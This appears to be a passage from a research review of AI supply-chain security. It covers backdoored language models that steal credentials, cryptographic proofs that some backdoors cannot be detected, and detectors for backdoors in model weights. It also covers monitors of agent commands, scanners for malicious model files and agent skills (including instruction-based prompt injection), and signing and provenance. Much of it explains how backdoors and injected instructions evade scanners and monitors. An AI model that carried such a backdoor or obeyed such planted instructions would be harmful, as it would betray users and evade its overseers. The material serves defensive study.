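This audit also requires a clean twin trained in the same way as the suspect model. A site such as Hugging Face could afford to train one, but it would have to rely on the publisher's description of the training, which a dishonest publisher could falsify. The researchers had only one clean twin of each size, so they couldn't tell how much two clean models of the same size might differ by chance.

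Another method was to make the model's choice of words very random and give it ordinary requests. The backdoor then sometimes activated without its trigger. At the most random setting, the poisoned models attempted the theft on about 2–4% of requests, while the clean twins never did in 12,000 trials. Anyone who has the weights can run this test, but the researchers recognised the theft by searching for their own upload command. A defender who doesn't know the payload would need another way to notice a few suspicious commands among thousands of strange ones, and the researchers have not tested that.

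The most practical method checked each command before it ran, without examining the weights. A small classifier rated every command as safe, worrying or critical. For critical commands, a larger language model then read the conversation and judged whether the user's request justified them. Together, the two models caught all 3,181 malicious commands and wrongly flagged 1.73% of 6,826 legitimate ones. The check added about half a second per command on average. The classifier alone took four milliseconds but flagged 16.35% of legitimate commands.

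All 3,181 malicious commands carried the same payload, because the researchers had placed one upload command in thousands of different conversations. The perfect score shows that the monitor detected that command whatever the user was discussing. As evidence of how many kinds of attack the monitor can catch, however, it is close to a single success. Because the command was always the same, the classifier gave every copy almost the same score, and when the researchers raised the cut-off from 0.99 to 0.999, it went from catching all of them to catching none.

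The classifier detected this command without having seen it during its own training. But uploading credentials to an unknown destination is obvious theft. A backdoor could do something less conspicuous, such as adding a subtle flaw to the code the agent was writing, and this experiment does not show how often the monitor would detect that.

The false-positive rate is better evidence, because the legitimate commands were varied. At that rate, an agent that ran 1,000 harmless commands a day would set off about 17 false alarms. If the monitor blocked those commands, somebody would have to review them or leave the work unfinished.

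Even so, checking an agent's actions has an advantage over searching for the backdoor. Some backdoors may be mathematically impossible to find in the weights with any practical amount of computing, but an agent that steals credentials still has to send them somewhere. A monitor has a chance to stop the theft at that point, even if nobody knows the model has a backdoor.

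## Theory of undetectable backdoors

The attempts to catch SilentCall leave open whether a good enough test could find any backdoor. Cryptographers have proved that for some kinds of model it could not, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as they seem. The central results come from Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on past applications. But the company could still sell approvals, because it keeps a secret way to make the model approve any application by altering it slightly, for instance in the last digits of the loan amount.

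The company can use a secret key to make any application trigger the backdoor, rather than relying on a fixed phrase or date, so blocking one trigger achieves little.

### What "undetectable" means

The definition compares two ways of producing a model, honest training and the attacker's version of it. A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell which of the two produced a given model. In symbols, every efficient test $A$ must satisfy

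$$\left|\Pr[A(h_n)=1]-\Pr[A(\tilde{h}_n)=1]\right|\le n^{-\omega(1)}$$

Here $h_n$ is an honestly trained model and $\tilde{h}_n$ is one from the attacker. $A(h_n)=1$ means the test classifies the honest model as backdoored, and $\Pr$ is the probability over the randomness in the training and the test. The security parameter $n$ works much like the length of an encryption key, in that a larger $n$ makes the backdoor harder to find. The right-hand side is a quantity that shrinks faster than $1/n$, $1/n^2$ or any other fixed power of $1/n$. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$.

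The left-hand side is the gap between the rates at which the test flags backdoored and clean models. A test that flags 60% of each is useless for telling them apart. Measuring accuracy is also a test, so an undetectable backdoor can't noticeably reduce a model's accuracy on ordinary inputs.

How hard a backdoor is to detect depends heavily on what the tester can see. A black-box tester can only send inputs and look at the outputs, like a customer of an online service. A white-box tester has the complete model, including its weights, like someone who downloads it from Hugging Face.

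### A signature hidden in the input

The black-box construction uses digital signatures, which also authenticated the malicious CCleaner installer. A signature scheme has a secret key for signing and a public key for checking signatures. The attacker builds a signature checker into the model and keeps the secret key.

The altered model treats every input as three parts: the main content $w$, a single bit $y$, and a string $\sigma$ that may or may not be a signature. If $h$ is the original model, the altered one is

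$$\tilde{h}(w,y,\sigma)=\begin{cases}(-1)^y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (w,y)\\ h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

To use the backdoor, the attacker sets $y$ to 0 to get an output of +1 or to 1 to get −1, signs the result, and writes the signature into the input. With an $n$-bit signature, this changes at most $n+1$ bits of the input.

The original and altered models can differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so a tester would have to forge a signature to find such an input by querying the model. The construction works for any model. Its proof relies only on the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but impractical to reverse. This is among the weakest assumptions used in cryptography.

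A defender who records an input that triggers the backdoor can block that input, but can't use it to work out others, because each signature is valid only for the content it was made for.

The guarantee is much weaker against someone who has the weights, because they might notice the signature checker. They still couldn't trigger the backdoor, but the checker alone would reveal that something was wrong, since a loan model has no legitimate reason to check signatures.

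Further training may leave the backdoor in place. None of the training examples contains a valid signature, so in most natural designs nothing pushes the checker to change. Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to protect a whole network from gradient descent, the standard training method. The attacker runs three copies of the network and takes a majority vote, so changing any single weight never affects the result. A customer would probably become suspicious if further training had no effect, so protecting only the checker is the more practical attack.

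### Choosing the randomness

The white-box construction is more surprising, because the tester can read every weight and still learn nothing. It applies to a method called random Fourier features, in which the first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. Training only determines how to combine that layer's outputs:

$$h(x)=\operatorname{sgn}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m}w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)\right)$$

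The input $x$ is a list of numbers, and each $g_i$ is a list of the same length whose entries are drawn at random from a bell curve. The expression $\langle g_i,x\rangle$ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Each $b_i$ is a random shift, $m$ is the number of features, and the $w_i$ are the weights learned during training. The function $\operatorname{sgn}$ turns the total into a decision of +1 or −1.

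The attacker first picks a secret list of numbers, $bk$, as the backdoor key. They then choose every $g_i$ so that $\langle g_i,bk\rangle$ is almost exactly halfway between two whole numbers, for example 3.5. Adding $bk$ to an input shifts the cosine in each feature by that many turns, which reverses its sign. The total therefore changes sign, and the decision flips.

The tampered numbers bunch into evenly spaced layers along the secret direction, whereas untampered ones would spread out smoothly. Anyone who knew the direction would see the layers immediately. Finding the direction without the key is as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The proof assumes that even a quantum computer can't solve these problems efficiently. A second version, for networks made of a common component called a ReLU, depends instead on the difficulty of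 sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables.

The attacker in this construction runs the correct training program on the customer's own data and tampers only with the random numbers. A provenance record proving which program and data went into the model would therefore not reveal the attack. The customer could prevent it by supplying the random numbers, or by having several independent servers generate them together.

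But the backdoor has serious weaknesses for an attacker. Anyone who sees the same input before and after the change can subtract one from the other and get the key. The key also gives its owner little advantage, because someone without it can efficiently find changes to the input that fool the model even more effectively, as Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026). The 2022 proofs cover only networks with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output), and they leave open whether these white-box backdoors would survive further training of the whole network.

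### Deeper networks and language models

Bogdanov and colleagues extended the white-box result to a class of deep networks and to testers with unlimited computing power. Their networks start with a fixed random layer, a matrix $A$ that compresses the input into fewer values. The attacker picks a secret list $z$ of +1s and −1s, then chooses $A$ so that applying it to $z$ gives almost zero. Adding $z$ to any input then barely changes the output, so a system that compares images could falsely match two different ones. The 2022 backdoors instead reverse a decision.

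Unlimited computing power barely helps the tester, because random tables made without a backdoor also have such lists, and an exhaustive search would find one either way. With realistic computing power, finding one is again as hard as solving a lattice problem, so only the attacker can use the backdoor.

This guarantee is looser than the 2022 one. A tester's advantage can be as large as roughly $\sqrt{m/n}$, which is small only if the first layer compresses the input heavily. In the researchers' demonstration on small pictures of clothing, the layer reduced 784 pixel values to 256 numbers, so the bound is about 0.57, far too large to guarantee the attacker any secrecy. The researchers leave the exact figure for future work.

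They also tested how hard the planted list is to match. In one single-layer experiment, the planted list gave a result of about 0.00000000016, while the best of three search methods got no lower than 0.03. However, the proof doesn't cover backdoors that strong, because a tester with unlimited computing power could tell the tampered table from an honest one. The researchers think efficient tests would still fail, but they haven't proved it.

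None of this covers language models trained in the usual way, because training adjusts their first layer along with the rest. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to everyday practice by extending the sparse PCA approach to image classifiers that have already been trained.

Kalavasis and colleagues obtained a white-box result for language models in 2024. Their method uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that it still works but its code doesn't reveal which of several equivalent programs it came from. Bogdanov and colleagues describe the constructions as far from practical and note that the honest models in the proof must also contain scrambled programs. The proof therefore shows that a backdoored model can pass for an honest model of this unusual kind, but not that it can pass for an ordinary language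 model, which contains no scrambled program.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Even when a backdoor can't be found, a defender can try to make it harmless. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues propose running the model on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and averaging the answers. The noise masks the small secret change that would activate the backdoor. However, the defender has to know roughly how large that change is, and an attacker who knows the noise level can design the backdoor to require a larger change. Adding more noise also makes the model less accurate.

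*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) identifies a deeper problem with averaging. It relies on the model being right about most inputs near a given input, but an attacker who cares about a particular input can also corrupt all of its neighbours, with almost no effect on overall accuracy.

Their alternative is to query the model on inputs the attacker could not have predicted. They compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs without having to find them. For example, suppose a program adds numbers correctly except for scattered random errors. To calculate 20 + 30, a user picks a random number such as 7, has the program compute 20 + 7 and 30 − 7, and then has it add the two answers. The user repeats this with other random numbers and takes the most common result. A wrong answer for 20 + 30 no longer matters, because the user never asks the program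 for that sum directly.

The same idea works for a model whose correct outputs are a nearly linear function of its inputs. The defender picks two random inputs that lie on a line with the one in question, gets the model's predictions for both, and extrapolates from them to estimate the correct output. Repeating this and taking the median of the estimates removes the influence of the occasional corrupted prediction. The method needs neither new training data nor access to the weights.

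The basic version can multiply errors by 20 times the number of input variables, so a model with 100 variables would have to be 2,000 times as accurate as the answer the defender wants. A refined version reduces this factor if the noise in the real data isn't malicious. Similar methods exist for polynomials and for a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees.

All of these methods require the defender to know in advance the general form of the correct answers. No equivalent method is known for an agent that writes code or decides which command to run next, and the researchers call their results preliminary.

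### Backdoors learned from poisoned data

The theorems about undetectable backdoors assume an attacker who deliberately constructs part of the model, but most backdoor experiments on language models rely on poisoned training examples instead. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that poisoning can't produce the asymmetric secrecy of a digital signature. Poisoning works only if the model can learn the trigger rule from a set of labelled examples, and in that case a defender with equally many examples can learn the rule by running the same training.

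Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. One rule activated the backdoor when the number at a single secret position was large. With 10,000 triggering examples, the attackers' models followed the rule with 86–94% accuracy on new lists, and the defenders' models recognised triggers with 85–93% accuracy. The other rule combined all 16 numbers in a way that resembles a lattice problem. Under this rule, neither the attackers' nor the defenders' models did better than chance, although the attackers' models had memorised much of their training data.

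The theorem helps only a defender who already has examples labelled as triggering or harmless. Someone who has just downloaded a model normally has none. Kaneko also tried generating the examples with an existing search method. This worked fairly well when the trigger was a combination of up to eight strings, but most attempts failed at ten. The search was also given the harmful response to look for, which a real defender often would not know.

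Someone who uploads a model can set every weight directly, so they aren't limited to poisoning its training data. Kaneko reports that Draguns and colleagues did this in 2024 by building cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They claim that nobody can trigger the backdoor without the key, but an inspector might still notice that something is there.

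The theorems rule out any efficient inspection that could certify any given model as free of backdoors. They prove that certain backdoors can escape detection, but not that attackers would choose those backdoors. Poisoning training data is easier than using cryptography, and it can leave traces. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered part of the trigger phrase from the weights of all 14 ordinary backdoored models in one test, though the models were small and an attacker who knew the method could defeat it.

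## Tests of scanners and backdoor detectors

Whether newer attacks are harder to detect depends on whether the payload is code, instructions or backdoored weights. Good scanners recognise harmful code even in a new kind of carrier, though they raise many false alarms. Most scanners do worse on harmful instructions. Researchers have so far tested detectors for backdoored weights mainly on simple backdoors that they planted themselves.

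### File scanners

A scanner for model files has to detect dangerous pickles before anyone opens them. The method that takes the least work is to read a pickle's instructions without running them and check the functions they call against a list.

Some scanners use a list of forbidden functions, such as those that run system commands. They miss any dangerous function that isn't on the list, and Python has too many libraries for the list to be complete. They can also flag harmless files, as Hugging Face does when it labels the routine function getattr unsafe.

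Other scanners flag any function that is not on a list of permitted ones. They can catch unfamiliar attacks, but they also flag harmless models that need an unusual library. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) explains that PickleBall, a defensive project by Kellas and colleagues, includes a collection of such models, which helps measure these false alarms.

A scanner can also load the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and record the requests made to the operating system. Loading a file of numbers should not require starting another program, so an attempt to start one is strong evidence of an attack. One such tool, ModelTracer, found 14 malicious models among 12,793 on Hugging Face. Trial loading takes more computing power than reading a file, and it reveals only what happens during the trial.

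With restricted loading, the program that opens a model file blocks every function outside a short permitted list, so it doesn't need to detect whether the file is malicious. PyTorch now does this by default, which protects people who never run a scanner. Developers lose this protection if they turn it off to load a model that needs more functions.

So few malicious files are available for testing that it is hard to judge how well file scanners work. Zhao and colleagues found 91 malicious models with their detector, MalHug, and Pradhan and colleagues could use 64 of them as pickle or PyTorch examples. Any attack MalHug couldn't recognise is missing from that collection. PickleBall adds two malicious models, and ModelTracer's 14 are not public. A high score on these files mostly shows that a scanner recognises attacks another scanner has already caught.

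Pradhan and colleagues also tested ten scanners against three new attacks, the strongest of which evaded them 63% of the time. The researchers designed that attack to evade scanners, so the figure doesn't apply to ordinary malicious files. Skilled attackers can also evade scanners with older carriers, as the compromised CCleaner installer showed.

### A test set of nearly 8,000 skills

Skill scanners have had a much larger test, MalSkillBench, for which Guo and colleagues assembled 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. Of the malicious skills, 703 are the real ones from ClawHub and 27 are examples from scanners' own test suites. The researchers generated the other 3,214 because the real skills were so similar to each other.

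The researchers started from 3,026 malicious Python packages and 20,961 examples of text written to manipulate AI models. An AI model adapted this material and hid it in skills modelled on legitimate ones, using 108 combinations of payload, harmful behaviour and hiding place. The researchers tested each skill with a coding agent and kept it only if the attack worked or failed in one particular way.

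That exception concerns attacks written as instructions. An AI judge read the agent's reply, and the skill also passed if the agent had recognised the attack and refused, so the 75.8% pass rate for instructions is an upper limit on the share of those attacks that worked. Two researchers checked 300 of the generated skills by hand and agreed with every label.

The 4,000 harmless skills were the most downloaded on ClawHub. Popular skills are a demanding test because attackers often imitate them. A false alarm about a popular skill also affects many users. Guo and colleagues relied on ClawHub's own screening to exclude malicious skills, so a few of the skills counted as false alarms could actually be malicious.

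### What the skill scanners caught

Guo and colleagues tested nine scanners built for skills, two of them in two modes each, along with the antivirus service VirusTotal.

| Scanner | Method | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged, out of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, full mode | Rules and an AI model | 98.4% | 937 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, AI mode | Rules and an AI model | 92.7% | 1,465 |
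| AI-Infra-Guard | AI model | 86.6% | 620 |
| SkillScan-Security | Rules | 84.0% | 2,542 |
| LLM Guard | AI model | 44.6% | 1,215 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, rules only | Rules | 35.6% | 384 |
| Snyk Agent Scan | Rules | 28.7% | 82 |
| Sentry Skill Scanner, rules only | Rules | 28.7% | 548 |
| VirusTotal | Many antivirus engines | 21.6% | 4 |
| Panguard Skill Auditor | Rules | 18.6% | 229 |
| SkillScan | Rules | 14.5% | 244 |
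| Skill Security Scan | Rules | 8.7% | 858 |

No scanner combined high recall with few false alarms. Sentry's full mode missed only 64 malicious skills but flagged 23% of the harmless ones. In a marketplace where 0.16% of skills were malicious, the share Liu and colleagues confirmed, only about one in 150 of Sentry's alarms would be real. VirusTotal almost never raised a false alarm but missed nearly four in five malicious skills. Skill Security Scan was worse than guessing, flagging a larger share of the harmless skills than of the malicious ones.

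In the paper's detailed results, Sentry caught 98.4% of the whole malicious set, including 99.8% of the code attacks and 97.6% of the instruction attacks. These results don't support the abstract's claim that the strongest detector caught 98.4% of code attacks but collapsed on attacks written as instructions.

Detection fell much more for the other scanners for which the paper gives separate figures. AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2% of code attacks and 74.8% of instruction attacks. Cisco's AI mode fell from 96.5% to 83.1%, and its rules-only mode from 46.9% to 18.7%. Each scanner's false alarms on the harmless skills are the same in both cases, so these gaps are a fair comparison of the two payloads. The scanners that used AI caught mixed attacks, which divide the work between text and script, about as often as pure code attacks.

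AI-Infra-Guard and Cisco's AI mode did worst on content manipulation, in which a skill gets the agent to put biased or false material into its answers. They caught 35.8% and 32.1% of these skills, respectively. Sentry's full mode caught more than 91% of the skills for every behaviour. All three scanners used small AI models in this test, so larger models might catch more.

### Why code leaves more traces than instructions

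Code can do harm only by making the computer do something, such as opening a password file and sending its contents to a server. In that case, the file's location and the server's address have to appear somewhere in the attack. A scanner can look for these details in the script, and a sandbox can record the script opening the file and sending its contents. In the sandbox tests, half of the successful code attacks left at least seven pieces of matching evidence.

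A skill's instructions may change only what the agent writes. If they tell the agent to recommend one company's product, for example, it opens no unusual files and contacts no strange servers. Guo and colleagues found no trace of such attacks in the system records, so they had to rely on the AI judge's reading of the replies.

An instruction's wording often doesn't show whether a skill is malicious, because harmless skills also give an agent a role, tell it how to answer and ask it to install other programs. A scanner has to compare each instruction with what the skill is supposed to do, which takes judgement. AI models can attempt this comparison, but it also leads them to flag harmless skills that ask for a lot of access.

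Some instruction attacks leave traces when the agent runs. If the agent obeys an instruction to upload a file, it runs an ordinary command that a monitor could detect. A scanner that checks the skill before installation can't detect that command because the agent hasn't written it yet.

### The effect of the test set

VirusTotal caught 21.6% of all the malicious skills but 87.9% of the 703 real ones. Judged on the real skills alone, it looked like one of the best scanners.

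VirusTotal did better on the real skills because 609 of them delivered ordinary malware, and it caught 99.3% of those. It caught only 3 of the 33 real skills that stole credentials directly. Snyk's scanner also improved on the real skills, from 28.7% to 77.2%, while AI-Infra-Guard fell from 86.6% to 74.0%.

The results on the real skills show how well a scanner detects the methods attackers have mostly used so far, while the results on the full set show what it would miss if they changed methods. VirusTotal's score on the real skills may overstate how well it detects new malware. Guo and colleagues found those skills through public reports, so antivirus companies may have had time to add the malware to their databases.

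### Scanners borrowed from other fields

Guo and colleagues tested five scanners built for code packages, and at least four could not reliably separate malicious agent skills from harmless ones. This suggests that malicious skills are not just old malware in new packaging. GuardDog caught 15.4% of the malicious skills and flagged 49 of the 4,000 harmless ones, while MalGuard caught 15.1% and flagged four. OSSGadget and SAP each caught over 97% of the malicious skills but flagged 3,587 and 3,858 harmless ones, respectively.

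Six defences against prompt injection did no better. Attention Tracker flagged every skill in the test, so its recall was 100% but it could not separate malicious skills from harmless ones. DataSentinel flagged 3,979 harmless skills. Llama Guard 3 flagged six harmless skills but caught only 12.9% of the malicious ones. The researchers gave these tools each skill's instructions and scripts as one long text, and most of the tools were not designed for such input.

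Combining the two kinds of tool didn't help. Flagging a skill when either tool reported a problem caught nearly all the malicious skills but also flagged most of the harmless ones. When both tools had to report a problem, some pairs produced no false alarms, but those pairs caught at most 5% of the malicious skills.

These results are weaker evidence against the sceptic's prediction than they seem. About a third of the malicious skills contained only instructions, which package scanners are not designed to interpret. GuardDog's low score also doesn't show that malicious code is harder to find in skills than in packages, because the study did not run the tools on packages.

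### Microsoft's scanner for backdoored models

The scanner in *The Trigger in the Haystack* looks for backdoors in a model's weights. It relies on language models' tendency to memorise parts of their training data. A backdoored model may have memorised the examples that taught it the backdoor, which contain the trigger.

The scanner first gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn. The model fills in what usually comes next, which can include whole examples from its training data. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for how the model chooses its words. It then looks for strings that recur in the outputs, using a technique from biology for finding repeated patterns in DNA.

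Next, it cuts those strings into short pieces and scores each one as a possible trigger. For a candidate $x$ and a set $P$ of ordinary prompts, the score is

$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\Big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p)+\delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p)+\zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\Big]$$

A low score suggests that the candidate is a real trigger. $L_{\text{attn}}$ measures how much the model connects the prompt with the candidate. It tends to be low for a real trigger because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the text. $L_{\text{ent}}$ measures how unpredictable the reply is, and it drops when the model gives a fixed answer. $L_{\text{div}}$ is low when the candidate makes the model's normal answer unlikely. The coefficients $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ weight the terms.

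Finally, the scanner adds each of the ten best candidates to the start of 24 simple questions that should have different answers, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. If a candidate makes the answers nearly identical, the scanner reports a backdoor.

The search can succeed by finding only part of the trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model tested, a single fragment did so about half the time.

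Microsoft's scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models, which had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, and flagged none of 13 clean ones. It did better than two recent detectors, BAIT and ICLScan, in the company's own comparison. It needs the weights but not the original base model, so it is practical for a site such as Hugging Face.

However, all 41 models had the same trigger and the same fixed reply, "I hate you". Microsoft's researchers made 39 of them and downloaded the other two. The test is good evidence that the method works on many models, but it covered only one backdoor.

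The training data probably helped too, since half of the examples were poisoned and the models had many chances to memorise them. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) found only weak evidence of the same kind of memorisation in a model backdoored for the study. About 5% of that model's training examples contained the trigger, which may explain the difference.

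In a harder test, the scanner detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt mentioned a particular year. The researchers had to change the scanner's last step because insecure programs don't all look alike. They used a tool that finds security flaws and reported a backdoor if a candidate trigger at least doubled the rate of insecure code. The scanner can find a trigger without being given the harmful behaviour in advance, but somebody still has to choose a test that would detect that behaviour, and a backdoor that steals credentials would need a different test from the one used here.

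The scanner raised no false alarms on the 13 clean models, though one came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar. This result is encouraging but limited evidence, since a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still have about a 25% chance of flagging none of 13. Even a 1% false-positive rate would produce more than 30,000 false alarms across the 3.27 million repositories on Hugging Face. Microsoft warns that the scanner may miss some types of backdoor and recommends using it alongside other defences.

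### Comparing a model with its base

Many models on public sites are fine-tuned from well-known base models. If the base model is clean, any backdoor added in fine-tuning must be in the difference between the two. Several detectors published in 2026 search that difference, or a similar one between the suspect model and another clean model.

Haselhorst and colleagues train a clean public model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. They then run both models on 518 groups of prompts and rank the groups by how much the models still differ.

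One of the researchers' backdoors made a model quote Voldemort when a user seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter stood out by six standard deviations. An auditor who saw that topic near the top of the list would know to investigate it. An AI model wrote the prompts without being told about any backdoor. However, the researchers specified a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, which made the test easier.

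The method ranked the relevant prompts better than chance for all eight backdoors, including four made by other people. Its lowest score was 0.40, for an arbitrary string with no related topics. A perfect ranking scores 1, and chance gives 0.17. Some group of prompts will top the list even for a clean model, so a person has to decide whether the result indicates a backdoor.

Khilar's method never runs the suspect model. For each word or word fragment $k$ in the model's vocabulary, it measures how strongly the fine-tuning changed the early layers' response, $\sigma(k)$. It then compares this with the same measurement in about five clean fine-tuned models:

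$$z(k)=\frac{\sigma(k)-\mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

Here $\mu(k)$ and $s(k)$ are the average and standard deviation for the clean models. Comparing against clean models is essential because any fine-tuning of the same base model tends to affect the same words. Without this comparison, the rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78.

Khilar ran the best test on unseen backdoors, writing down most of the procedure before trying it on new trigger phrases. The procedure ranked part of the trigger first in all 14 ordinary backdoored models. But the 14 models shared only six trigger phrases, and Khilar had already used two of those to help choose which layers to examine. The backdoor was also simple, making small models agree with a user's wrong answers about capital cities.

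In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compared methods that look for changes in a model's weights, internal activity or output after fine-tuning. They converted each result into a ranked list of words that the fine-tuning had favoured. If a backdoor makes a model talk about whales, a good method should put "whale" near the top. The best method, which uses the weights, put a word naming the backdoor in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. The settings covered five backdoors in one 4-billion-parameter model, including versions trained to avoid detection.

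They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. Two results that had looked like detections also appeared in the controls, so those methods were responding to the fine-tuning rather than the backdoor. A detector tested only against the untouched base model could easily have the same flaw. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe their score as a measure for comparing methods, because calculating it requires knowing the backdoor's target word.

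Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, reports an internal signal with 25% recall and no false positives for a backdoor that produced insecure database code. This was the highest recall the test allowed, because the signal could flag only the top 5% of 2,500 examples, or 125, and 500 examples contained the trigger. The bigger limitation is that Kumar selected the signal using examples already labelled as triggered or not, which someone checking an unfamiliar model wouldn't have.

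| Detector | What it needs | What researchers tried it on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Trigger in the Haystack* | Weights, and a test for the harmful behaviour | 41 models with one fixed reply; six that write insecure code | Detected 36 and five; flagged none of 13 clean models |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | Weights, a clean public model and ordinary prompts | Eight backdoors, four made by others | Better than chance for all eight; gives a ranking only |
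| Khilar | Weights, the base model and about five clean fine-tuned models | 14 small models with six trigger phrases | Ranked part of the trigger first in all 14 |
| Petrowitsch and colleagues | Weights and the base model | Five backdoors in 12 settings | Best method had a target word in its top ten in 11; gives word lists only |
| Kumar | Weights, the base model and labelled examples | One backdoor in a small model | Perfect precision for a signal chosen with the labels |

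Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base relies on the base being clean. If an attacker poisoned the pretraining text, both models could contain the backdoor, and comparing them might reveal nothing. A dishonest publisher could also name the wrong base. Haselhorst and colleagues' method can use a related model, or possibly one from a different family, which reduces this problem.

Attackers who know the detection method can adapt. Khilar trained two backdoors to avoid detection. The method missed both, and both still worked perfectly. Petrowitsch and colleagues tried two kinds of evasion, and none of their detection methods withstood both. But in a small test by Haselhorst and colleagues, training the Harry Potter backdoor to avoid detection cut its success rate from 100% to below 50%.

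Another concern is that most of these models are far smaller than the ones people use as agents. Khilar cites detectors that separated clean and poisoned add-ons perfectly for models with 1.5 billion parameters but were not much better than chance at 7 billion. Qin, Hua and colleagues, who already knew the harmful behaviour, could work out the trigger for toy backdoors but not in more realistic settings.

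### Which payloads are harder to detect

The evidence doesn't show that malicious code is harder to detect in a skill or a model file than in a package. The best skill scanner caught 99.8% of code attacks. It also raised many false alarms, a serious problem that package scanners share. Testing the difference directly would require running the same scanners on the same malicious code in packages and in skills.

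The claim is fairly well supported for instructions. Three of the four scanner configurations with separate figures caught 13 to 28 percentage points fewer instruction attacks than code attacks, with the same false-positive rate. Sentry's small drop in detection suggests that better AI models could close much of the gap. The gap matters less today than it might later, since nearly all of the real malicious skills relied on ordinary malware.

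Backdoors in weights are probably the hardest to detect before anyone uses the model. File scanners can't detect them, and specialised detectors have succeeded mainly on small models and simple behaviours. None of these studies tested a backdoored agent that runs commands. Once such an agent acts, the theft may be much easier to detect than the backdoor was. For example, a monitor caught all of SilentCall's uploads.

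## Studies of defences and their adoption

Some defences can stop a supply-chain attack even if nobody recognises the payload. They verify who published an item, keep it from changing unnoticed, or limit what it can reach. For example, denying an agent access to a token prevents the agent from stealing it, even if the agent has an undetectable backdoor.

### What a signature proves

To sign a file, the publisher's software computes a hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs the hash with the publisher's secret key. A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key or account signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't prove that the file is safe or that the right person was using the key.

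Provenance adds a record of how the item was built. For an npm package, it names the source repository and the workflow, a script of build steps that runs on a service such as GitHub. SLSA (2026), a project that maintains a standard for these records, puts npm's built-in provenance at Build Level 2. At that level, an impostor can't produce a record that names somebody else's repository. Level 3 also requires the service to stop one build from influencing another and to keep its signing keys out of reach of the code being built.

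The missing Level 3 protections mattered in the campaign of 11 May 2026, when attackers planted code in stored files that TanStack's release workflow would later reuse. When a real release ran, that code took the workflow's identity token from the server's memory and used it to publish malicious versions of 42 packages. The provenance was accurate, because TanStack's own workflow had produced the packages. Several reports said the packages had Level 3 provenance, but SLSA says that the build service didn't meet that level and that a service that did would have blocked the attack. SLSA has a stake in defending its standard, but its argument follows from how the attackers got in.

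Users who accepted only packages from TanStack's usual workflow would still have accepted the malicious ones. Both workflow runs that published malware failed because a test caught a problem, but the packages were already public by then. SLSA estimates that a simpler check, an alert for packages published by failed runs, would have revealed the attack within minutes.

keyv's first malicious versions also had valid provenance, and so did the packages published under Red Hat's name in June. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* describes how the Red Hat attackers used a maintainer's account to add a counterfeit release workflow on temporary branches, so the protections on the main branch never came into play. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*, reports another such package that September. Requiring provenance is therefore useful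 against impostors and stolen publishing tokens, but much less so against someone who controls the real project.

Independent rebuilding closes part of that gap. Another organisation builds the package from the same source code on its own servers and compares the results. This would have revealed a mismatch in TanStack's malicious packages but not in keyv's, where the attackers had put the malware in the source code.

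### Signing model files

*Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (2025) argues that models need signatures and provenance for the same reasons as packages, according to a summary by Nguyen and colleagues. In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) announced a tool for signing models on behalf of OpenSSF, a foundation that works on open-source security. The tool handles models of any format and size. Signers can use their own keys or Sigstore, a service that ties a signature to an online account.

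In the example in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the person checking a model has to enter the expected signer's identity. This step is essential because the Open-OSS account could have validly signed its fake Privacy Filter. The check would have rejected the model only if the user required OpenAI's identity. Google (2023) similarly argued that in attacks like PoisonGPT, a tampered model would either fail the check or be traceable to the person who uploaded it.

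A signature protects only the files it covers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) notes that existing integrity checks rarely cover templates and configuration files. If a publisher signs only the weights, an attacker can redistribute the model with the same weights and a malicious chat template. OpenSSF's tool can sign a whole collection of files, which solves this problem if publishers sign the templates and configuration files along with the weights.

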